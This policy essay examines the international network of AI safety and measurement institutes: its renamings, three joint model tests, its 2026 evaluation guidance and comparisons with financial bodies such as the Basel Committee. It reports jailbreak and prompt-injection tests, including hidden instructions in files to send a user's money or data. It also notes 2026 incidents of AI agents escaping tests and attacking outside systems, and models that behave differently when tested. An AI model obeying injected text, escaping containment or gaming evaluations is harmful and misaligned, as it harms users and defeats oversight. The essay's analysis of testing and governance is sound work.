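Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that it would stop working on bias and free speech and concentrate on the most serious risks. Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad 'despierta'* presents the change as an attempt to move closer to the Trump administration. The timing fits that interpretation, since Britain had joined the United States that same week in refusing to sign the communiqué of the Paris AI summit, which about 60 states endorsed.

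The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in mid-2025, a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a turn away from "safety". In May 2026 its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also renamed the institute's consortium of more than 280 outside organisations. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026), the consortium will now also promote American AI technology.

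The institutes' work probably changed less than their names. CAISI still evaluates the most advanced models, and the consortium has a group on chemical and biological security. But the British government dropped some of its work on social harms while keeping its work on dangerous capabilities, and the US government put measurement and innovation first. NIST (2026) added in February that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

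### The network's members and meetings

The network goes back to the AI summit in Seoul, where ten countries and the EU issued a statement of intent on 21 May 2024 to cooperate on AI safety science. Germany and Italy joined the statement but have no seats of their own in the network. Kenya has a seat, although CFG does not list it among the countries that joined in Seoul.

The members launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. They agreed that assessments of AI risk should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, criteria that were unlikely to be controversial. Governments and charities pledged money for research on AI-generated content, according to NIST's 2024 fact sheet on the launch.

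The members met again in Vancouver in July 2025 and in San Diego that December, and they dropped "safety" from the network's name as well. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's press release of 9 December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, says the San Diego meeting confirmed the change the week before. The date is easy to get wrong because members have since put the new name on older work. For example, the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) uses it for a February 2025 test.

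Britain became the network's coordinator at the same time. The press release defines the job loosely, as helping to shape rigorous ways of measuring AI. The British institute, which publishes as UK AISI, took on turning the members' discussions into written guidance during 2026. The members planned to meet next at an AI summit in India in early 2026. They finished the first document around the time of their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, held alongside a large machine-learning conference with companies and civil society groups present.

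China has never been listed as a member. The San Francisco meeting was open to scientists from governments outside the network, but the American announcement did not name those governments. The reports on the later joint tests list no Chinese participant, and Singapore and Australia ran the Mandarin tests. Chinese officials meet members elsewhere. China signed the Paris communiqué and belongs to the United Nations, whose 193 members set up a scientific panel on AI. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, would like to link that panel with the network. Any contact between China and the network itself is either informal or unpublished.

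### Three joint tests

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | General knowledge, invented facts, languages | Safeguards in ten languages; cybersecurity | AI agents: data leaks, fraud, cybersecurity |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in the language part | Two unnamed models, in the part on leaks and fraud |
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
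| Other participants | Not named | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, US | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |

The first test was a pilot on an open-weight model from Meta, which anyone can download, so no company had to grant access. The American team asked the model questions in 14 languages, and it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The three teams also found that small differences in method, and in how they had optimised the model, could affect the results, which is a problem for institutes that hope to rely on each other's tests.

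In the second test the members asked whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe the procedure:

1. The institutes started with 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and *jailbreaking* (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). They translated over 6,000 prompts into nine other languages, although some languages got only part of the set.
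2. Singapore's institute put the prompts to both models in all ten languages.
3. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.
4. People who knew the language judged the same answers, and their verdict counted if the two differed.

On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and every language was within about 10 to 15 points of it. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some of the other languages.

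The AI judge was less reliable than the teams would have liked, disagreeing with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Most often, the judge accepted an answer because it began with a warning, even though harmful advice followed. In Japanese, this disagreement was larger than the gap between languages that the test was measuring. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average, but an institute using only the AI judge could still have got the size of the gap badly wrong.

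Canada's team criticised the design in its own chapter of the report. The team had translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts stopped making sense. One was meant to test whether a model would help to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016. The team strongly advised the network to allow for such differences next time. It also found no significant difference in how often the models gave unacceptable answers in Cantonese and English, but it had used only 148 prompts. The whole test was also limited by having a single run and few reviewers for most languages.

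The third test covered *agents*, AI systems that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send somebody the user's money or data. In a third group, the request was vague or carelessly risky, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data could be lost or leaked.

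This time two AI models acted as judges, and they disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the tasks and judges were different. The human reviewers could also see the AI verdicts, which probably made them agree more often. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network, so no Indian institute could check the Telugu and Hindi results.

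Adan and colleagues examined who controlled these tests and found that the leading institutes ran the models and built the scoring tools every time. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but Singapore ran them and scored them by its own method. Canada, a much richer country, has no recorded model runs either, so money alone does not explain the division. The reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than the other members', and they don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. The United States helped lead the pilot, but it gave only some input on cybersecurity in the second test and took no part in the third. Adan and colleagues found no further test in the network's publications up to October 2026.

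The members were testing their methods more than the models. They did not say which of the two models in the second test did worse, or name the models in the third. The exercises put little pressure on any company, which may have made them easier to agree on.

### The best-practice document of July 2026

At San Diego the members had agreed on eight general points, including that tests need clear objectives, reports should let others repeat the work, and evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. They left five questions open, such as how much to publish about dangerous capabilities (UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). Seven months later, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, turned part of this into practical advice for third-party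 evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments.

The advice follows the order of the work:

1. Decide why you are testing and define exactly what you want to measure.
2. Choose existing sets of test questions (*benchmarks*) that measure it. Avoid any that the best models already answer almost perfectly or may have seen in training.
3. Adjust the prompts and settings until the model shows what it can do, using different questions from those in the final test.
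4. If an AI model does the scoring, compare its verdicts with human ones on a representative sample.
5. Start with small runs, keep full records and read some of the transcripts.
6. Look for hidden faults. The model may have found the answers online or changed its behaviour because it could tell that it was being tested, or the company hosting it may be running a degraded version.

The third step matters because evaluators who keep adjusting prompts on the same questions will end up with an inflated score. The members suggest 2 to 5 questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With a benchmark of 200 questions, that could mean 4, 150 and 46. If a model gets 70% of the 46 right, its score has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, compared with about 6 if the evaluator had used all 200. A small evaluator therefore has to choose between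 a biased score and an imprecise one, unless it can find a larger benchmark. The members acknowledge in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

The document does not cover how to write new tests or interpret results, how to test safeguards or agents, or how to measure whether AI helps people to do something dangerous. It therefore omits much of what the institutes had practised together, since the second joint test was largely about safeguards and the third was about agents. It also gives no specific advice on testing in several languages, although that was one of the eight points from San Diego. The members advise evaluators to check AI judges against people, but set no limit on how much the two may disagree. They describe *preregistration* (fixing the plan before collecting any data) as best practice, but only in the glossary.

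The members admit they don't know whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough, or what an evaluator with little money should do first. Several institutes published separate papers on the questions raised in San Diego. France's institute advised evaluators to ask which decision a test will inform and to start with light tests. Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible except details that could help an attacker. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the next round of guidance.

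Much of the advice builds on a draft by NIST, and the members refer readers to that draft at nearly every step. The United States therefore strongly influenced the advice, even though it had not taken part in the most recent joint test.

### What the network lacks on paper

The published documents contain little about how the network runs itself:

- **Charter.** The nearest thing is the mission statement that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued on 21 November 2024. It names four areas of work (research, testing, guidance and inclusion) and qualifies each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". It has no rules on joining, leaving or suspending a member.
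- **Secretariat.** The documents mention none. Britain coordinates, and members take turns to host meetings.
- **Budget.** There is no common fund. The launch announcement counted more than $11 million for research, but each donor controlled its own share. The largest pledge for a single year, $3.8 million, came from the American foreign aid agency USAID, which the Trump administration closed in 2025.
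- **Voting rule.** Members write of agreement and consensus but do not explain what happens if one of them objects. At San Diego they listed the points they could not agree on as open questions.
- **Duty to adopt.** No member has promised to follow the best-practice document, even in its own tests.

Members may have working rules that they haven't published. The Americans announced before the San Francisco meeting that members would discuss governance, structure and how often to meet, but the mission statement from the meeting covers none of these topics.

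## Whether the AI institutes could take the same path

The Basel Committee gave up its only specific task within a year and had no common capital rule until 1988, so comparing a two-year-old network of AI institutes with today's Committee would be unfair. The table instead lists nine conditions that helped the financial clubs and shows whether each already exists for the institutes.

| Condition | What the financial clubs had | What the AI institutes have | Verdict |
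|---|---|---|---|
| A shock | Herstatt's failure in 1974, Lehman's in 2008 | AI agents that escaped from tests and attacked outside systems in 2026 | Partial |
| A patron able to convene | The G10 Governors, then the G7 and G20 | The governments at the 2024 Seoul summit; Britain, which wants to raise AI standards in the G20 | Partial |
| Members with power over firms | Supervisors that could license, inspect or restrict banks | One regulator, the EU's AI Office, among ten members | Partial |
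| A modest first task | The 1975 paper on home and host supervisors | Three joint tests and a guide to automated testing | Present |
| A dominant pair of states | The US and Britain, with the two main financial centres | The US has most of the leading developers, but no partner of similar weight inside the network | Absent |
| A lever | Access to New York and London | The EU's AI Act, and proposals to pool other markets | Partial |
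| A host | The BIS | None, though Britain coordinates | Absent |
| A political mandate | The G20's London declaration of 2009 | A 2024 statement of intent to cooperate on safety science | Partial |
| Outside checking | IMF assessments from 1999, peer reviews from 2012 | None | Absent |

Some of these conditions matter more than others, and in finance they didn't all arrive at once. At the end of 1976, when the Basel Committee was as old as the network is now, it had a recent shock, a patron, a host, a modest first agreement and members with power over banks. The British-American draft was ten years away, the G20's mandate more than thirty and peer review about thirty-five. The network can probably do without outside checking for now. Its lack of a host and its shortage of members with legal powers are more worrying, because the Committee had a host and members with such powers from the start.

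### The incidents of 2026 as a founding shock

*Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a "warning shot" to itself and the world. Anthropic's models had also breached three organisations during tests. On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The most important governments were less concerned. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems, and Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Herstatt led to a committee because it alarmed the central bank governors, who could create one, and because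 banks in other countries bore much of the loss. Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, so Washington could treat the attack as a domestic matter. The incidents have given the institutes a good reason to meet, but so far they haven't made the United States want a common rule, though a similar attack that did serious damage in another country might.

### Why the resemblance is real

The institutes employ people who can do the work. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff each, mostly technical, and typical budgets of around $10 million a year. The British institute had a budget of about £50 million, and the EU expected its safety unit to have about 50 people. These staff numbers compare well with the FSB's secretariat of 38, though an institute also has to run its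 own tests.

The institutes also share methods more than bank supervisors did in 1975. The British and Singaporean institutes publish their testing software, so an official in Nairobi or Ottawa can run the same questions on the same model and compare the answers. When the Basel Committee first met, a British supervisor relied on conversation and custom, and couldn't have repeated a German colleague's examination of a bank.

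Like the early clubs, the network began without a treaty, which let its members change its name and choose a coordinator in 2025 without asking any parliament. They also disagree about a good deal, which is normal at this stage. The first Basel delegates didn't intend to harmonise their rules, and their successors spent years unable to agree on a definition of capital.

The institutes probably have less time, though. The Basel Committee produced its first agreement in under ten months, while the network took twenty months to finish its first guidance document. The Committee then needed about thirteen years to agree on a common minimum standard, and at that pace the network would have one around 2039. Banking was still recognisably the same kind of business in 1988 as in 1975, so the delay did limited harm to the rule, but nobody can assume that AI systems will change as little.

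### Where it breaks down

The Basel Committee's members ask each other to send officials senior enough to commit their institutions. Few of the AI institutes' directors could commit anyone. When CSIS surveyed the institutes, South Korea was setting its own up inside an electronics research organisation, Japan's was in an agency that promotes information technology, and Singapore's was in a university centre. If all ten directors agreed that developers must report within a week whenever a model escapes a test environment, only the EU's office could back the rule with its own legal powers.

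In the United States, individual states are gaining regulatory powers over AI, but they have no seat in the network. *United States*, a lawyer's summary by Tam from November 2026, reports that Congress had passed none of the bills that would require audits or testing before release. California, however, has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. There is a precedent for including such authorities in IOSCO, whose founding members included Ontario and Quebec because Canada's provinces regulate securities. The network could invite California for the same reason, although the federal government might well object.

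Ministers can also easily change or close most of the institutes, whereas central banks usually have laws that protect them from sudden redirection. By October 2026 the American institute had its third name in under three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A new name does little harm by itself, and the Basel Committee has changed its own. But in October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked Congress to give the American institute a basis in law before the end of that year, and the government has renamed it twice since. Other members can't plan five years of joint work around a partner whose purpose may change with a new minister.

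In 1987 the American and British governments could set terms because foreign banks wanted to do business in New York and London. LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, argue that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members could do something similar by opening their combined markets only to companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. The idea is sensible, since developers need foreign customers. But foreign businesses and governments also want American models, and Washington has shown that it will withhold them. Earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, NDTV Profit reports. A country that shut out an untested model would immediately put its own companies at a disadvantage, because they would have to use a worse model than their competitors.

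China makes this harder because it is home to most of the leading developers outside the United States but has no seat. The Basel Committee also wrote its first capital rule without China, but Chinese banks then did little business abroad. Anyone can download many Chinese AI models, so a rule that covered only American companies would leave a large gap.

### The missing capital ratio

The institutes have no equivalent of the 8% minimum capital ratio to negotiate over. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), written partly by former AI officials of the US National Security Agency and NIST, argues that there is no settled science for assessing the most advanced models. Models quickly reach top scores on the available benchmarks, evaluators often omit the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate issued on one date means little when the developer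 keeps changing the system.

For example, in October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test it developed with the American institute. It has 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. The margin of error on that top score is only about 4 percentage points, so it is reasonably precise, but it is hard to know what a regulator should do with it. A model that scores higher is a better assistant for both chemists and poisoners. A limit of 60% would rule out the most useful models, while a rule that models must refuse risky questions would need agreement on which questions are risky. Scale found that the models' ratings of risk varied widely from the experts', and that models usually answered even when they had flagged a question as potentially dangerous.

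Bank supervisors can publish a capital formula, but AI institutes have to hide part of their tests, which makes their rules harder for outsiders to trust. A bank that raises its capital ratio to satisfy its supervisor can absorb larger losses, whereas a developer that trains its model on the test questions gets a better score without making the model safer. Scale keeps DualChem's questions private for this reason.

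This difference is easy to exaggerate. Banks gamed the 1988 risk weights too, and officials had needed well over a decade to agree on even a crude definition of capital. But those officials started from the balance sheets that every bank already kept, and AI developers keep no comparable records of how dangerous their models are. For the next few years, the institutes are more likely to agree on what developers must test and report than on a score that a model must reach.

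### Proposals for a secretariat

Most of the published plans for the network date from 2024 and assume that Washington would help to lead it. *Safer together*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, sets out three ways to run a secretariat:

- Members could take turns, as the G7 countries do. Every member would get a say in the agenda, but priorities would shift with each change and the network would keep losing its institutional memory.
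- One country could host it permanently. This is stable and makes use of existing staff, but other members may suspect the host of serving itself.
- An organisation such as the OECD or the United Nations could host it. The network would gain legal immunity, a wider reach and a way to share costs, but decisions could become slow, the focus on the most advanced AI might weaken, and companies might be less willing to give access to their models.

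Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, proposed a mixture. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, would fill permanent positions, and other members would fill one to three more in turn. CSIS wanted influence to follow contributions of money, staff and expertise, and thought the United States should aim to earn the lead. (Microsoft, which builds AI systems and has an interest in how governments test them, paid for the CSIS paper.)

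Events since then count against permanent seats. The United States took no part in the network's third joint test, and in the autumn of 2026 it briefly cut the British institute off from new American models. A secretariat run by those two governments would have struggled that year. CSIS's rule has the advantage that a member's influence shrinks when its contribution does. IOSCO similarly allocates most of its nominated Board seats by market size.

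A hosted secretariat looks better than its critics suggest. They worry about access to models, but an office that only keeps records, drafts texts and organises meetings doesn't need it. Adan et al. advised against having a secretariat handle models, and wanted companies to keep sharing unreleased models with individual institutes. The FSB's directly attributable costs are about CHF 400,000 per member of staff, so an office of five might cost only CHF 2 million a year, or CHF 200,000 each if the ten members split it equally. The OECD would be the easiest host, though China doesn't belong to it. The BIS has its own income, and its owners also run the clubs it houses, but no AI organisation has both of these features.

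### Who should belong, and for which standards

The same 2024 plan sorts members into three tiers. Countries with an established institute would be core members with votes. Those at an earlier stage would be associates, who could join working groups but not vote. Companies, universities and other governments could be observers on particular projects. CSIS also proposed requiring newcomers to show a minimum level of expertise before joining.

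Tiered membership would let the network include China without giving it full access. Adan et al. suggest that the Chinese government could be an associate, or that bodies such as the Shanghai AI Lab could be observers. Britain did something similar at its 2023 summit, when it invited Chinese officials to some meetings and not others. But the offer may not appeal to Chinese officials. Before 2009, China could comment on Basel rules but not decide them. Associate status would repeat that arrangement, though China has much more weight in AI than it had in banking then.

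In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) asks which countries should write each kind of standard. She rates three groupings on how fast they could write and revise a standard, how legitimate others would find it, and how much expertise they have.

| Grouping | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
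| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the Seoul group | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries, through the existing standards bodies ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

These ratings are Fort's judgements, and events have weakened at least one of them. She expected the Seoul group to work quickly because its members think alike, but by 2026 the American and British governments plainly disagreed about how much international oversight AI needs. Her reasons for doubting the worldwide route still hold. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI had 39 participating members in 2024, and such standards bodies normally revise a text every five years. Fort also notes that most institutes would need a wider mandate to write standards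 in any of these groupings. Matching the group to the task is still good advice, and it fits the financial record, in which twelve countries wrote the capital rule and more than a hundred agencies now exchange evidence.

### What the institutes can safely tell each other

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, suggests that before sending anything to the other members, Britain and the United States ask whether it contains a company's confidential information and whether a leak could help somebody build more capable systems or misuse existing ones. If neither is true, they should share it. If either is true, they should keep it back for now or give it only to a trusted ally. Unclear cases need individual decisions.

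Applied to particular kinds of information, the test gives these results:

- Share: definitions of an AI incident, standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, and lessons about how to run an institute.
- Decide case by case: detailed testing methods, forecasts of what future models could do, and test results once a model is on the market.
- Keep back: results for unreleased models, access to those models, confidential technical details, and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies.

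A network that followed this closely would share most freely the information that matters least in an emergency. German officials kept quiet about Herstatt in 1974 for reasons much like Thurnherr's, and the Basel Committee still couldn't make information sharing a minimum standard in 1992. The reasons are good, because companies that can refuse access may do so if their secrets spread. Thurnherr does allow that institutes could share less detailed versions of cyber incident reports, and the network could probably gain most from sharing those.

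### A stability board for technology

In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board in *Foreign Affairs*, modeled partly on the FSB. The FSB is an appealing model because it brings ministries, regulators and standard setters together without a treaty, but it coordinates bodies that already existed and had their own rules. The Basel Committee, for example, was 34 years old when G20 leaders created the FSB. An AI version would have few established bodies to coordinate, and it would probably spend its first years on the work the institutes are already doing, with more ministers involved.

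The FSB has begun to treat AI as a danger to banks and markets. On 28 August 2026 Andrew Bailey, its chairman and the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. Muncaster quotes his warning that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and damage confidence across markets, especially because many firms depend on a few suppliers. He urged firms and authorities to prepare for more software flaws, the need for faster repairs and disruption at several firms at once, and to be able to rebuild critical systems on empty machines.

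Bailey asked for preparation, not new rules on AI developers. But the FSB's members supervise banks, which are among the customers that AI companies most want. If supervisors told banks to use only models that a public institute had tested, developers would have a commercial reason to cooperate with the institutes, and no parliament would need to pass an AI law. This approach is narrow, and bank supervisors may not want to vouch for tests they don't control, but it is one of the few existing ways to influence AI developers.

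### The rival routes of 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on their own standards body, which they reportedly hope to launch by early 2027 with no government oversight (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves.

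Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the standards body in July 2026. Companies would hand over a model up to 30 days before release. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he expected most of the money to come from the industry. The companies wanted federal oversight, but the plan for it stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration.

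FINRA works under the SEC, a government regulator, and its board has more public governors than industry ones. Without that oversight, an AI body would lack an important part of the FINRA model. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares AI companies paying their own evaluators to the firms that paid credit rating agencies to rate them before the 2008 crisis. It recommends that only neutral funders pay for writing the standards, while the industry pays for shared testing equipment. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel". Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, have also criticised self-regulation.

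The authority could still overtake the network. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of press reports, says that the companies are discussing whether the authority should test models itself, which the American institute does now. If it did, the American institute would have much less to offer the network's other members. Other countries would then be reacting to a finished draft, as they did to the British-American one in 1987, but three companies would have written this one. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo are likely to be reluctant to accept such a body's judgement.

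The White House has set deadlines for the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the White House, says the companies must hire an outside auditor by the end of December and have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also promised to publish a roadmap for monitoring whether models get into systems in unexpected ways. Nobody can enforce these promises, but outsiders can at least check whether the companies meet the deadlines.

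*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the heads of both companies again asked for tighter rules and pointed to their own decisions to hold models back. In the 1980s, American banks similarly accepted stricter capital rules more readily if foreign rivals would face them too. Companies that have already slowed down have a reason to want a common rule, and that incentive could help the institutes more than any argument about safety.

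Other governments want something more official. On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. LaForge and Orr count more than 30 political leaders who support a call for an international AI agency, and want middle powers to bring an agreed plan to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. An agency with legal powers would probably need a treaty, and a treaty without the United States and China would cover few of the companies concerned. The FSB's members decided against a treaty in 2012, when they had much more in common.

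The United States and China have opened their own channel. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a line for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing called the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Their developers matter most, so the two countries come closest to the dominant pair that finance had. But the British and American supervisors of 1986 had similar methods, a shared aim and banks that wanted a deal, while China and the United States are rivals that have so far agreed mainly to talk. If they agreed on a common way to report incidents, the network's members would have good reason to copy it.

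### Three moves open to the institutes

The institutes can't give themselves legal powers, but they could do three things in 2027 without waiting for a treaty or a change in US policy.

The institutes could write a short charter and find a host. The charter should state who can join, how a member leaves or loses its seat, and what happens when a member objects. Britain is well placed to push for this. LBC reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has made a single set of global standards the main focus of its G20 presidency. Signs of progress would be a published text, money from at least four or five members, and staff who stay in their jobs when the coordinating country changes. It would be a bad sign if the network still depended on one government's goodwill at the end of the year.

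They could also agree on how to report incidents, dividing the work much as the 1975 Concordat divided supervision. Suppose an American developer's AI agent escapes from a test and copies records from a French hospital:

1. The American institute, as the home authority, gets the developer's logs and finds out how the agent escaped.
2. The French institute, as the host, establishes what the agent took and warns others that use the same software.
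3. Each sends the other its findings, and together they send the remaining members a short report without the details that would help an attacker.
4. Once the developer has fixed the fault, the members publish the report.

The agreement would be weakest at the start, because the American institute can't force a company to hand over its logs. California requires large developers to report critical incidents, which is a practical reason to include the state. The members would first need a common definition of an incident, which Thurnherr lists among the things they can safely share. The number of reports exchanged would be a fair measure of success. A handful in the first year would be respectable, since IOSCO's memorandum also drew few requests in its early years. The best evidence that the agreement worked would be an institute reporting on a company from its own country. If another escape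 made the news and the members had exchanged nothing about it, the agreement would have failed.

Finally, they could make one test good enough for a regulator to rely on. Three institutes would each run the same model on their own set of, say, 600 comparable questions and publish the results before discussing them. If the model's true score were 67%, chance would usually make two institutes' scores differ by no more than about 5 points, so a larger gap would suggest a difference in method that they needed to fix. Once the gaps were small, members could recognise each other's results, and a developer would face one test instead of ten. The EU's AI Office could then accept the test as evidence under its code of practice, which would give it legal weight in at least one large market. A developer that delayed or changed a model because of a result would show that the test mattered. If the members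 kept publishing advice that none of them had to follow, the network would be a useful place for specialists to meet but would not set standards.
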